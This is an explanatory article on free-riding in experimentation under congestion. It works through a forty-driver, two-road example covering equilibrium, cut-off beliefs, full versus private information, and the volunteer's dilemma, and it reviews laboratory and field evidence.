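# Free-riding on experimentation in congestion games: why one driver explores and the rest wait

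## The problem: a costly test whose result everyone can use

Free-riding on experimentation occurs when several people could use an option of unknown quality, but each would rather someone else bear the burden of trying it. For example, forty drivers make the same trip every morning and can take either of two roads. They all know how long the safe road takes at any level of traffic. The risky road is in either good or bad condition, and nobody can be sure which until someone drives it. If one driver tries it and finds it good, all forty can use it from the next morning on. If it is bad, that driver loses an hour, and the other thirty-nine learn to avoid it without losing any time.

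The question matters in practice because navigation services such as Waze and Google Maps learn about road conditions from their users. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (2025) proves that when users strongly suspect a hazard, the short-sighted routing common in such services explores less than would serve all users best over time. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) mention similar situations outside traffic, in which firms invest in uncertain technologies or policymakers test new policies.

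### Congestion and equilibrium

For example, the safe road might take 20 minutes plus half a minute per car, so the trip would take 40 minutes if all forty drivers used it. The risky road might take 10 minutes if it is good and 100 if it is bad, plus the same half a minute per car.

This is a congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources, here roads, and the cost of using a resource depends on how many players choose it. The economist Robert Rosenthal began the study of such games in 1973.

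A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "take the safe road". A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. Nash (1950) set out this distinction in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, at which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Suppose everyone already knows that the risky road is good. If thirty drivers take it and ten take the safe road, all forty need 25 minutes. A driver who switched from either road to the other would need 25 and a half, so nobody switches. Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

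Identical drivers who cannot talk to one another have no way to decide which of them should take the risky road, so we consider mixed strategies, in which each driver chooses at random. If each took the risky road with a probability of one in forty, one driver would go on average, but nobody would go on about 36% of mornings, and two or more would go on about 26%.

### Belief, and why a loss today can be worth taking

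A player's belief is the probability they assign to the risky option being good. Bayes' rule determines how evidence should change that belief. Suppose drivers think a road is equally likely to be good or bad, and then hear a rumour of roadworks. Such a rumour spreads with probability 0.9 if the road is bad and 0.3 if it is good. Out of 100 such roads, there would be rumours about 45 of the 50 bad ones and 15 of the 50 good ones. So 15 of the 60 roads with rumours are good, and the drivers' belief falls from one half to one quarter.

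Driving down the road settles the matter in one trip. Many models make learning slower than that. In the one that Renault and colleagues use, a good risky option pays off on any given trial only with probability λ, and a bad one never does. A single success therefore proves the option good. A failure lowers a belief *p* to

*p*(1 − λ) / (*p*(1 − λ) + 1 − *p*).

When λ is one half, a failed trial lowers a belief from one quarter to one seventh. The player is still unsure and has to decide whether another trial is worth it.

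Suppose there is a single driver and both roads are empty. The safe road takes 20.5 minutes. The risky road is 10 minutes faster if good and 80 minutes slower if bad, so if the driver thinks there is a one-quarter chance that it is good, testing it loses 57.5 minutes on average. A driver who cares only about today should therefore stay on the safe road. But a driver who finds the risky road good saves 10 minutes on every later trip, while one who finds it bad returns to the safe road and loses no more time. The test therefore saves an average of 2.5 minutes per later trip and breaks even after 23 of them.

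With *n* trips still to come after today's, the test is worthwhile when 10*p*(1 + *n*) exceeds 80(1 − *p*), or equivalently when the driver's belief *p* is above a cut-off of 8/(9 + *n*). The cut-off is 8/9 for someone making a single trip and 1/4 for someone with 23 more trips to make. Even with the same belief about the road, the driver with more trips ahead has a lower cut-off because a discovery would save time on each of them.

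Economists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki) describes exploration as trying each option to find the best one, and exploitation as using the option that currently looks best. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a favourite restaurant and one that has just opened. A test is worth more than its immediate payoff because the player can act on good news and ignore the option after bad news. This extra worth is called option value. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) uses option value to explain why a lone player accepts a small expected loss now, at beliefs where a short-sighted player would already have stopped.

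### Why each driver would rather wait

With forty drivers, one driver bears the loss from a test and all forty share the benefit. Everyone starts on the safe road, which takes 40 minutes. A driver who believes there is a one-in-four chance that the risky road is good can expect a trip of 78 minutes on it, a loss of 38. If the road is good, the drivers spread over both roads from the next morning and everyone needs 25 minutes, 15 fewer than before. Since the chance of this is one in four, the test saves each driver an expected 3.75 minutes on each later trip, or 150 minutes for the whole group. In expectation, the group recovers the 38 minutes on the next morning, but the driver who made the test needs eleven later mornings to recover them.

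The test produces information, which is a public good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains, economists use this term for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. Information about a road qualifies because one driver's knowing that the road is good doesn't stop another from knowing it too, and a stream of cars is hard to hide. The road itself does not qualify, since every car slows the rest. The encyclopedia entry similarly counts the idea of a steam engine as a public good, but not any particular steam engine. Much of what is peculiar to experimentation under congestion arises because drivers can all share the information but slow each other down when they use the road.

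An experimenter is a player who takes the risky option while its quality is still unknown. A free-rider stays on the safe road and uses what an experimenter finds out. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) pointed out that when players can learn from one another's trials, information is a public good, which leads to a free-rider problem. Later work builds on this connection.

*The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes cases where nobody produces the good from cases where some people produce it and the rest benefit without contributing. If each of the forty drivers must choose today between testing and never testing, either case can arise, depending on how many trips lie ahead.

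- With ten or fewer later trips, the test does not pay for any single driver, even one who is certain that nobody else will go. Nobody goes, although the group would gain from a test after a single further morning.
- With eleven or more, a driver who was certain that nobody else would go would go. The same driver would be better off still if another went instead. And once one driver is on the risky road, a second who joined would lose 39 minutes on average and find out nothing new.

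If the future is long enough, one driver explores and the other thirty-nine wait. This differs from the textbook free-rider problem, in which contributing is a mistake whatever others do. For example, two neighbours each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. A neighbour who pays alone ends up 50 worse off, and one who expects the other to pay does better to listen for free, so neither pays. A driver, however, has a reason to explore if they expect no one else to, and only then, so the drivers' difficulty is deciding who will do it.

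Free-riding on information can be severe even when the information is very cheap. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes people who choose in turn between two actions, one of them right. Each sees the earlier choices and can buy a private clue that is right more often than wrong. If the price is low enough, the first person buys a clue and follows it, so the second can infer the clue from that choice. A second clue that agreed would change nothing, and one that disagreed would cancel the first and leave the odds even, so copying would still be as good as switching. A clue is therefore worth nothing to the second person or, by the same reasoning, to anyone later. However small the price, only the first person buys a clue, and everyone else copies that person's choice.

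### Two ways in which one driver affects another

An externality is an effect of one person's action on others that the person has no reason to take into account. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish information externalities from payoff externalities. An information externality works through what people know, as when one driver's discovery changes what the others choose and therefore what they gain. A payoff externality affects others directly. For example, one more car slows the road whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

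Payoff externalities cause waste even when drivers have full information. In the equilibrium with a good road, thirty cars use that road and ten use the safe one. Each trip takes 25 minutes, for a total of 1,000. If five drivers moved back to the safe road, the total would fall to 975 minutes, with fifteen drivers needing 27.5 minutes and twenty-five needing 22.5. But no driver chooses to move, because the safe road would then take longer than 25 minutes. More exploration would not help, since the drivers have nothing left to learn.

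When a driver has to explore first, the two externalities interact, because a discovery that helps everyone else also brings traffic that reduces the experimenter's reward. In this example, an experimenter who found the road good and kept it secret would drive it alone in 10.5 minutes and save 29.5 minutes a trip. Once the others learn of it and start using the road, the saving falls to 15 minutes. With secrecy, the savings would make up for the test after six later trips instead of eleven.

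That second effect is missing from the standard economic models, in which each player has a separate copy of the same slot machine and one player's pull doesn't reduce another's payoff. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe the externalities in these models as mostly informational. In one exception, Thomas's *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion* (2021), only one player at a time can occupy the safe option. In another, by Cripps and Thomas (2019), people who see a queue learn from its length, and those at the front delay those behind. The example of the forty drivers most closely resembles the model in *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (2020), which has one safe road, one risky road and a planner who wants some drivers to explore.

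### Forty drivers or a vast crowd

Traffic theory often replaces a finite set of drivers with a crowd so large that no single driver matters. For ordinary congestion, this simplification loses very little. Suppose the example had 40,000 drivers on roads a thousand times as wide. The safe road with everyone on it would still take 40 minutes, and three quarters of the drivers would still end up on the risky road if they knew it was good. But one driver's switch would change anyone else's trip by only 0.03 seconds.

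In a model of a vast crowd, each driver usually takes both the traffic and the supply of information as given. Such a driver tries the risky road only if it looks faster today, and never because the others would otherwise stay ignorant. The model therefore leaves out the most important consideration for experimentation, which is that if one driver doesn't explore, nobody else may. This consideration matters with forty drivers, so the two-road model uses a finite number of them, each able to change what the rest know and how long they spend on the road. *The Free Rider Problem* recounts how Hume described the effect of numbers in the 1730s. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project fails without them, but a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to others.

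### What theory, the laboratory and the field can contribute

We can use theory to work out what self-interested players would do under stated assumptions, and which assumption the result depends on. In the example above, changing only the number of later trips changed the outcome from no driver exploring to one driver exploring. To learn whether real people reason this way, we have to observe them.

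In a laboratory the researcher decides who knows what, which almost never happens on a real road. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which giving every user information made outcomes worse in the short run. In the long run behaviour adjusted, and informing some or all of the users gave more efficient results than informing none. Outside the laboratory it would be very hard to separate these two phases from everything else that changes over time. However, the laboratory setting is artificial, since participants face small stakes and a simplified problem.

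Field data record choices with real stakes but seldom isolate the motive behind them. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) studies a strike on the London Underground that pushed many commuters onto routes they did not normally use. Some never went back to their old route, and the paper concludes that a significant fraction of commuters had not been travelling by their best one. This is good evidence of too little exploration but weaker evidence of free-riding, because a commuter who has never tried another line may be waiting for someone else to report on it or may never have thought of looking.

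## The two-road model: why at most one driver explores

*Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* reduces the drivers' problem to two rounds. Somebody might explore in the first, and drivers can use what they have learned in the second. In each round, *N* drivers choose between a safe road and a risky road. A driver who shares a road with *x* − 1 others has a cost of *S*₀ + *S*₁*x* on the safe road and θ*x* on the risky road. θ is either *L* (low), which makes the risky road good, or *H* (high), which makes it bad, and it stays the same in both rounds. All drivers start with the same belief β that θ is *L*, and each wants to minimize their expected total cost over the two rounds.

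The paper's example again has forty drivers, with *S*₀ = 10, *S*₁ = 1, *L* = 0.9 and *H* = 150. If we read the costs as minutes, the safe road takes 50 minutes when everyone is on it. A driver alone on the risky road needs 0.9 minutes if it is good and 150 if it is bad.

In the previous section, a bad risky road added 90 minutes to every trip, however many cars were on it. Here, a bad road multiplies the effect of traffic, so two drivers on it need 300 minutes each. This difference matters when drivers can keep what they find to themselves.

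### The second round and the two assumptions

It is easiest to start with round two, when there is nothing left to explore for and each driver simply takes the faster road.

If the drivers know that the risky road is bad, all forty take the safe road and need 50 minutes. If they know that it is good, twenty-six take it and need 23.4 minutes each, while the other fourteen need 24 on the safe road. Nobody gains by switching, because a driver who left the risky road would need 25 minutes and one who joined it would need 24.3. The average trip takes 23.61 minutes. A planner who wanted to minimize total travel time would send twenty-four drivers down the risky road, but this would cut the total only from 944.4 minutes to 934.4.

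If nobody knows the road's condition, the choice depends on the expected value of θ, which is

μ = β*L* + (1 − β)*H*.

This is also the expected cost of driving the risky road alone. Let *F* stand for the cost of the safe road when everyone is on it, *S*₀ + *S*₁*N*. The model then rests on two assumptions:

- The condition of the road matters. At least one driver would use a road they knew to be good, and nobody would use one they knew to be bad, even to escape a full safe road (*H* > *F*).
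- Exploring means a worse trip today. Before anyone has tried the risky road, a driver alone on it expects to pay more than on a full safe road (μ > *F*).

In the example, μ is 150 − 149.1β, which is above 50 only when β is below about 0.67, so the results below cover only beliefs in that range. For these beliefs, nobody takes the risky road in round two without good news about it, and anyone who takes it in round one does so to learn about it.

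Under full information, every driver enters round two knowing what any experimenter found, whereas under private information only the experimenter knows. In *Information and Incentives in Online Platforms*, a 2022 doctoral thesis that covers the same two-stage problem, Meigs frames this as a navigation platform's choice of whether to share full, partial or no information with its users.

### Why two drivers never explore together

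In any pure-strategy equilibrium, at most one driver takes the risky road in round one. There are two separate arguments for this, one about information and one about crowding.

The information argument applies when everyone will hear the result. Suppose that *k* ≥ 2 drivers explore. Each driver's expected cost on the risky road is *k*μ, which is at least 2μ, while the cost on the safe road would be at most *F*, which is less than μ. A driver who switches to the safe road loses no information, because at least one other driver is still exploring and will reveal the risky road's condition to everybody. Any one of the *k* drivers therefore does better by switching, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

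The switch might also change which road this driver ends up on in round two, when the two roads are not quite equally fast. But in the example they differ by only 0.6 minutes, while the switch saves more than 50 minutes in round one.

The crowding argument holds no matter who hears the result. If two or more drivers explore, each expects to spend at least 2μ on the first trip. A driver who stayed on the safe road in both rounds would spend at most 2*F* in total, even if everyone else were there too. Since μ is greater than *F*, each explorer would expect to do better by staying on the safe road, even if the second trip after exploring took no time. When β is 0.6, for example, μ is about 60.5, so each of two explorers expects to spend about 121 minutes on the first trip, while two trips on the safe road take at most 100.

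Both arguments allow for a single experimenter, but they don't determine which driver that would be. They also don't rule out that two drivers who choose at random both happen to explore.

### Which assumptions each argument needs

The information argument is more general. It holds for any cost formula and any number of rounds, provided that one trip settles the road's condition, everyone hears the result, and exploring has a higher cost today than taking the safe road. With more than two rounds, the other drivers' later choices must also not depend on who explored. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* likewise treats the at-most-one result as general under full information and as specific to this model under private information.

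When information is private, only the crowding argument supports the conclusion that at most one driver explores, and that argument relies on features of the model that a real road might lack.

One is that travel time on the risky road is proportional to traffic, so a second driver doubles it. Suppose instead that a bad road adds a fixed 149.1 minutes, and that every car adds 0.9 minutes whether the road is good or bad. A driver alone on the road still needs 0.9 or 150 minutes, but a second driver now adds less than a minute. With β at 0.6 and private information, seven drivers explore in equilibrium. Each of them expects to spend 89.7 minutes over the two rounds, and would expect 90.4 after switching to the safe road. An eighth driver would expect to spend 91.2 minutes after joining them and 88.8 after staying on the safe road. All seven explore to learn the same fact, because none of them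 can learn it from another. If the result were public, six of them would stay on the safe road.

The crowding argument also depends on there being only two rounds. With three, a driver who always takes the safe road could spend up to 150 minutes in total, so the 121 minutes that each of two experimenters spends on the first trip no longer rules out exploring together. Two drivers still might not explore on the same morning. Each might prefer to wait a day and try the road alone, since a bad road is much worse with two drivers on it.

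Both arguments assume that the risky road looks worse than a full safe road. Without this assumption, several drivers may take the risky road because it looks faster today. At a belief of 0.9, a driver alone on the risky road expects a 15.8-minute trip. Three drivers take it, expecting 47.4 minutes each, because a driver who moved back to the safe road would need 48. They would make the same choice if there were no second round.

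Having enough drivers has a similar effect. At even odds, μ is 75.45. With forty drivers, the safe road never takes longer than 50 minutes. If sixty-six drivers all took it, it would take 76 minutes, which is more than μ, so at least one would take the risky road to avoid the traffic. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* makes the related point that drivers who arrive together tend to spread over different roads anyway.

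### When one trip does not settle the matter

A single trip may not reveal a road's condition. A driver might miss a patch of ice, or meet a delay unrelated to the road's condition. Li and Duan (2024) allow for such errors in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*. In their model, the platform combines the reports from a risky road by majority vote, and the vote becomes more accurate as more drivers take the road. For example, if each driver is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time.

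Noise of this kind weakens the information argument, since a second experimenter now adds information that the first could not supply, but it does not affect the crowding argument. In the two-round model, each of two experimenters would still expect the first trip to take 2μ, which is longer than two trips on the safe road, no matter how much they learned. So noise alone would not produce a second experimenter in this model. A second car would also have to slow the risky road less, or there would have to be more rounds in which to use the better information.

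Li and Duan's model uses the milder kind of congestion, in which each driver adds a fixed amount to a road's travel time. Several drivers can therefore take a risky road at once, but they do so to save time today, not to learn about the road. Suppose there are five drivers, the safe road takes 15 minutes plus one for each driver on it, and the risky road is expected to take 16 plus one for each driver. Two drivers then take the risky road and three take the safe one, and each trip is expected to take 18 minutes. If the risky road were expected to take 20 minutes or more before traffic, nobody would take it.

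Because these drivers ignore the future, the model cannot show whether a far-sighted second driver would explore, but it does show how the best number of experimenters changes. Li and Duan prove that too few drivers take the risky road when they strongly suspect a hazard, and too many when they suspect one only weakly. In one illustration, the switch from too many to too few comes at a hazard probability of 0.3. When errors do more harm in this model, the risky road becomes less attractive both to the drivers and to a planner who cares about the long run, and the gap between their choices narrows.

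Drivers can also overcome noise by taking turns. In *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, at most one driver sets out at a time, and each report shifts the shared belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose drivers report a hazard on 80% of trips when the road is bad and on 20% when it is good. Three reports of no hazard in a row then turn even odds into odds of 64 to 1 that the road is good, provided its condition has not changed. Later drivers benefit from all three observations, and no two experimenters have to share the road. Drivers cannot take turns this way in the two-round model, because only the first round's discoveries are useful.

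### How confident a driver must be to explore

At most one driver explores, and possibly none does. The outcome depends on whether a driver who expects everyone else to stay on the safe road would gain by exploring.

If nobody explores, every driver spends 50 minutes in each round, or 100 in total. A driver who explores and finds the road bad spends 150 minutes in round one and 50 in round two, and so loses 100. A driver who finds it good gains some amount that depends on who else hears the news. As for the lone driver in the previous section, exploring is worthwhile when the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

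β × gain ≥ (1 − β) × loss, or β ≥ loss / (loss + gain).

The right-hand side is the driver's cut-off.

Under full information, an experimenter who finds the road good saves 49.1 minutes in round one, because the trip takes 0.9 minutes instead of 50. In round two everyone knows that the road is good, twenty-six drivers use it, and the average trip takes 23.61 minutes. That saves the experimenter another 26.39 minutes, for a total gain of 75.49. The cut-off is therefore 100/175.49, which rounds to 0.57 whether the experimenter ends up on the slightly faster or the slightly slower road in round two.

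Under private information, the experimenter has the good road to themselves in round two and saves another 49.1 minutes. None of the others follow. A driver trying the road for the first time now would take 1.8 minutes if it was good, because the experimenter would be there too, and 150 if it was bad. On average, this is worse than trying it alone, which already looked worse than the safe road. The experimenter's total gain is 98.2 minutes, and the cut-off is 100/198.2, or about 0.50.

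A planner who wants to minimise total travel time also counts the effects on the other thirty-nine drivers. When one driver leaves the safe road in round one, each of the others saves a minute there. A failed test adds only 61 minutes to the group's total, because the experimenter loses 100 minutes and the others save 39. If the road is good, the group's total over both rounds falls from 4,000 minutes to 2,846.3, a gain of 1,153.7. The planner's cut-off is 61/1,214.7, or about 0.05.

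| Who decides, and who hears the result | Loss if the road is bad (minutes) | Gain if it is good (minutes) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver, under full information | 100 | 75.49 | 0.57 |
| One driver, under private information | 100 | 98.2 | 0.50 |
| A planner, for all forty drivers | 61 | 1,153.7 | 0.05 |

The same steps give general formulas. Let *G* be the average cost per driver in equilibrium when everyone knows the road is good, and let *C* be the lowest total cost a planner could achieve on that road and the safe road together.

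- Full information: (*H* − *F*) / (*H* − *L* + *F* − *G*)
- Private information: (*H* − *F*) / (*H* + *F* − 2*L*)
- Planner: (*H* − *F* − *S*₁(*N* − 1)) / (*H* − *L* + *NF* − *C*)

*Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* appears to have a sign error in the *S*₁ term of its planner's formula. The calculation above adds up the costs directly, so it does not depend on that formula.

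The planner would not send a second driver either. In the example, two experimenters would spend a total of 4μ minutes on the risky road in round one, compared with μ for one experimenter. The extra 3μ is more than 150 minutes, while the total time spent on the safe road would fall by only 87 minutes, and nobody would learn anything more. Self-interested drivers and the planner therefore agree that one experimenter is enough, but they disagree about how promising the risky road must look before that driver should go.

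At even odds, no driver explores under either full or private information, and the forty drivers spend 4,000 minutes in total. A planner who sent one driver to explore would cut the expected total to about 3,454 minutes.

Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the information externality. Of the 1,153.7 minutes the group gains when the road is good, the experimenter receives only about 75 under full information. The other drivers gain 39 minutes in round one because the safe road has one car fewer, and about 1,029 in round two because they know the risky road is good. The remaining 10 minutes come from the planner's better division of traffic in round two. Without that improvement the planner's cut-off would still round to 0.05, so the waste from selfish routing on a good road barely affects whether someone should explore it.

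Noise would raise a driver's cut-off. Suppose an experimenter under private information reads the road correctly only 80% of the time. The driver would then sometimes avoid a good road in round two and sometimes return to a bad one, so the cut-off rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. A driver with a belief of 0.55 would therefore explore if one trip settled the question, but not with this much noise.

### Why sharing the news can stop exploration

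The cut-off is higher under full information because, as in the previous section's example, other drivers switch to the road once they learn it is good. The experimenter's second trip on a good road takes about 23.6 minutes if the result is public and 0.9 minutes if it is private. If traffic did not slow the good road, the two cut-offs would be the same.

When the belief β lies between about 0.50 and 0.57, one driver explores if the result will stay private, and nobody explores if everyone will hear it. If β is 0.54, for example, the experimenter under private information expects to spend 93 minutes over the two rounds, 7 fewer than by staying on the safe road. Under full information, the same driver would expect to spend about 105 minutes, 5 more than by staying on the safe road, so nobody explores.

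But when the result stays private, the other drivers miss most of its benefit. At this belief, a private test saves the other thirty-nine drivers an expected total of 60 minutes, and only because the safe road is a little emptier. If someone made the test and everyone heard the result, those drivers would save about 595 minutes, but no one makes it because the experimenter would expect to lose 5 minutes. A planner can do better than either full or private information by advising only some of the drivers to use a good road, which leaves the experimenter with more of the reward.

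Outside this range of beliefs, sharing does no harm. Below 0.50, nobody explores whether or not results are shared. Above 0.57, one driver explores in both cases, and sharing the result saves the group substantial time. At a belief of 0.6, the expected total is about 3,338 minutes with full information and 3,919 with private information. Whether a platform should publish what its users discover therefore depends on whether someone would still explore if it did.

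Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, describe the same effect in a model where it is useful. Their model also has a safe road, a risky road and two rounds, but a planner already knows the condition of the risky road and recommends a road to each driver. In one version, drivers who take the risky road in round one see its condition for themselves. This gives a driver a reason to ignore advice to take the safe road, because seeing the risky road in round one helps the driver choose in round two.

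In one of their simulations, the road's condition was certain to stay the same from one round to the next, so this temptation was at its strongest. The planner's best policy was then to promise full disclosure in round two. Drivers then had nothing to gain from checking the road themselves in round one, so they were willing to follow the planner's advice. The promise prevents little useful exploration here, because the planner already knows what the drivers would find. When nobody knows the road's condition, the same promise can lead every driver to wait for someone else to explore, so no one does.

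## Who goes first, and when nobody does

Under full information and at a belief of 0.6, the two-road model has one experimenter in equilibrium, who could be any of the forty drivers. If nobody explores, each driver spends 100 minutes over the two rounds. A driver who explores alone expects to spend 60.5 minutes in round one. Everyone knows the result in round two, when the average trip takes 23.61 minutes if the road is good and 50 if it is bad, which gives an expected time of 34.2 minutes. The experimenter therefore expects to spend 94.7 minutes in total. The other thirty-nine spend 49 minutes on the safe road in round one, for an expected total of 83.2.

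Every driver, including the experimenter, is better off with one experimenter than with none. But each driver would save 11.5 minutes if somebody else experimented instead of them. The claim in *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* that the equilibrium is unique applies only to the number of drivers on each road.

If the drivers already know who will go first, none of them has a reason to change their plan. But identical drivers who cannot talk have no obvious way to settle who that will be. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes the same difficulty among victims of a theft, any one of whom could pay to punish the thief and recover everyone's money. If each waits for another to act, they may all lose what the thief took.

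### If every driver leaves it to chance

If the drivers have no way to tell themselves apart, they may all follow the same rule. "Always stay" is not an equilibrium, because one driver would gain by going, and "always go" would put forty cars on a road that may be bad. That leaves a rule where each driver explores with the same small probability *q*. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* considers only pure strategies, but we can calculate *q* from its costs.

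Drivers choose at random only if they expect the same total either way. Exploring has a cost in round one and a possible benefit in round two:

- A driver alone on the risky road expects to lose 10.54 minutes compared with a full safe road. Every other driver who also explores adds 60.54 minutes to that trip, and would have made the safe road a minute faster. Since 39*q* others explore on average, the expected loss is 10.54 + 39 × 61.54*q*, or about 10.54 + 2,400*q*.
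- The test helps the driver in round two only if nobody else explores, which has a probability of (1 − *q*)³⁹. In that case it saves an expected 15.83 minutes.

The two are equal when

10.54 + 2,400*q* = 15.83(1 − *q*)³⁹.

The left side rises with *q* and the right side falls, so the only solution is *q* ≈ 0.0018. There is then about a 93% chance that none of the forty drivers explores, even though a single explorer would save the group about 660 minutes on average.

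Each driver expects to spend 98.9 minutes in this equilibrium, barely less than if nobody could explore. A driver who was certain to be the only one exploring would spend 94.7 minutes. All the drivers, including the one chosen to explore, would therefore be better off if they agreed on who should go.

Much of the drivers' reluctance to explore comes from the risk that someone else will explore in the same round. If extra cars made no difference in round one, the 2,400*q* would drop out of the equation, *q* would rise to about 0.010, and the chance that somebody explores would rise to 34%. This risk therefore makes exploration about five times less likely, even though two drivers would almost never explore at once.

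When results stay private, each driver would instead prefer to be the one who explores, provided nobody else does. At the same belief, a lone explorer expects to spend 81.1 minutes and each of the others 98.4. If they all choose at random, the chance that somebody explores is about 27%. Each driver still expects to spend 99.5 minutes, slightly more than under full information, because those who stay on the safe road learn nothing.

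### The volunteer's dilemma

Without crowding in round one, the drivers face the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of the *n* players receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody volunteers, nobody receives anything. For the drivers, *b* is 15.83 minutes and *c* is 10.54 minutes.

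A volunteer is sure of *b* − *c*. A player who waits receives *b* unless all the others wait too. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others wait is exactly *c*/*b*, so each player volunteers with probability

*q* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

In a larger group each player volunteers less often, because the chance that all the others wait must stay at *c*/*b* whatever the group's size. The chance that nobody volunteers is *c*/*b* times the player's own chance of waiting, so it rises as the group grows and that chance of waiting approaches one. With the drivers' cost and benefit, the chance of at least one volunteer is 56% in a group of two and 34% in a group of forty, and it never falls below 33%.

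Diekmann connected this result to the diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to help less in an emergency when other bystanders are present. Diekmann also pointed out that players who randomize receive, on average, no more than a player who volunteers for certain. The same is true of the drivers when there is no crowding. Each expects to spend 94.7 minutes, as long as if every driver had to run a test.

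One solution Diekmann considered is superrationality, the idea that identical players should expect to reach the same choice by the same reasoning, and so should pick the rule that is best if everyone follows it. For the forty drivers, with crowding included, that rule is for each to explore with a probability of about 3.7%. Somebody would then explore 78% of the time, and each driver would expect to spend about 90 minutes. But a driver who trusted the others to follow the rule would expect to spend 86 minutes by staying and 181 by exploring, and so would never explore. Superrational play is therefore not an equilibrium, as Diekmann noted. He found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can talk freely.

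### How often people volunteer

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm the theory's prediction that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but typically not its prediction that larger groups more often end up without a volunteer. For example, Goeree, Holt and Smith tested groups of two to twelve people in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Individuals volunteered less often as the groups grew, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

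In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100 people. A volunteer paid 5 or 8 euros to give everyone in the group 10, and each person decided only once. For a group of 39, the formula predicts that 1.8% will volunteer at the lower cost and 0.6% at the higher, but nine of the 39 people (23%) volunteered at each cost. There was only one group of this size at each cost, but about a fifth also volunteered in the two groups of around 100. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the low-cost groups of three had none.

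Error or curiosity could explain part of this, since even rare lapses add up in a large group. If each of forty drivers tried the risky road one time in a hundred for either reason, somebody would explore on 33% of mornings, nearly five times as often as in the mixed equilibrium.

Some people also like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave everyone in a group ten dollars except one unlucky member. Anyone could give up one or four dollars to help that person, and the first to volunteer paid. People who only wanted that person to be helped had reason to wait until the last moment, yet between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first opportunity. The share was highest when helping cost one dollar and the experimenters publicly named those who paid.

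On a congested road, such eagerness could do more harm than free-riding. Surplus volunteers in these experiments wasted only their own money, and Kopányi-Peuker's larger groups still earned more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. But in the two-road model, nine drivers who explored together would each expect a first trip of 545 minutes. The group's expected total over both rounds would be about 7,540 minutes, compared with 4,000 if nobody explored. People might volunteer less readily if they knew that volunteers delay one another, but these experiments did not test that.

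### What can single out one driver

Differences between drivers can determine who goes first. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) studied a volunteer's dilemma in which one player stole 50 units from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. Doing so cost 25 units for any victim in some groups, while in others it cost 25 for one "strong" victim and 35 for the rest.

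In unequal groups, the mixed equilibrium oddly predicts that the strong player, who has the lower cost, acts less often. With two victims, the strong one is willing to wait only if the weak one acts half the time, whereas the weak one is willing to wait if the strong one acts just 30% of the time. However, evolutionary game theory, which studies what behaviour survives as successful strategies spread, favours the equilibrium in which the strong player always acts and everyone else waits. The 252 participants moved towards that outcome. Strong players at first acted less often in the larger groups, but over repeated rounds their rates became equally high in both group sizes. Among equals, people acted less often in groups of five than in groups of two.

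People can therefore settle who goes first without any discussion, provided everyone can see who has the least to lose by it. Among commuters, that might be someone with no fixed time to arrive at work. The differences between people were easy to see in this experiment, but they may not be among forty drivers.

If the drivers cannot see one another's costs, delay can reveal them. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) models a group in which each person knows only their own cost of providing a public good and can wait for someone else to provide it. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost eventually goes first. This is the best person for the group, but everyone goes without the good in the meantime.

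Even when everyone knows everyone else's costs, it may not be obvious who will volunteer. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, show that if the game can last forever, anyone might be the volunteer. A person who is sure that the others will never act does best to act at once, and the others then have no reason to. But if the game must end and volunteering has a fixed cost, reasoning backwards from the end normally leaves only one outcome.

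In this subject's first example, which has a 40-minute safe road, a test at a belief of one quarter had an expected cost of 38 minutes and saved each driver an expected 3.75 minutes per later trip. Suppose a test still has an expected cost of 38 minutes for Ada, but would cost each of the others 42 minutes.

- With 11 trips left after today's, a test would save each driver about 41 minutes. It is still worthwhile for Ada, but no longer for anyone else. Ada therefore goes.
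- With 12 left, a test would just pay for the others too, but they know that Ada will go tomorrow if nobody goes today. They wait. Ada knows this and goes today, to gain from one more trip.
- The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so Ada goes on the first morning.

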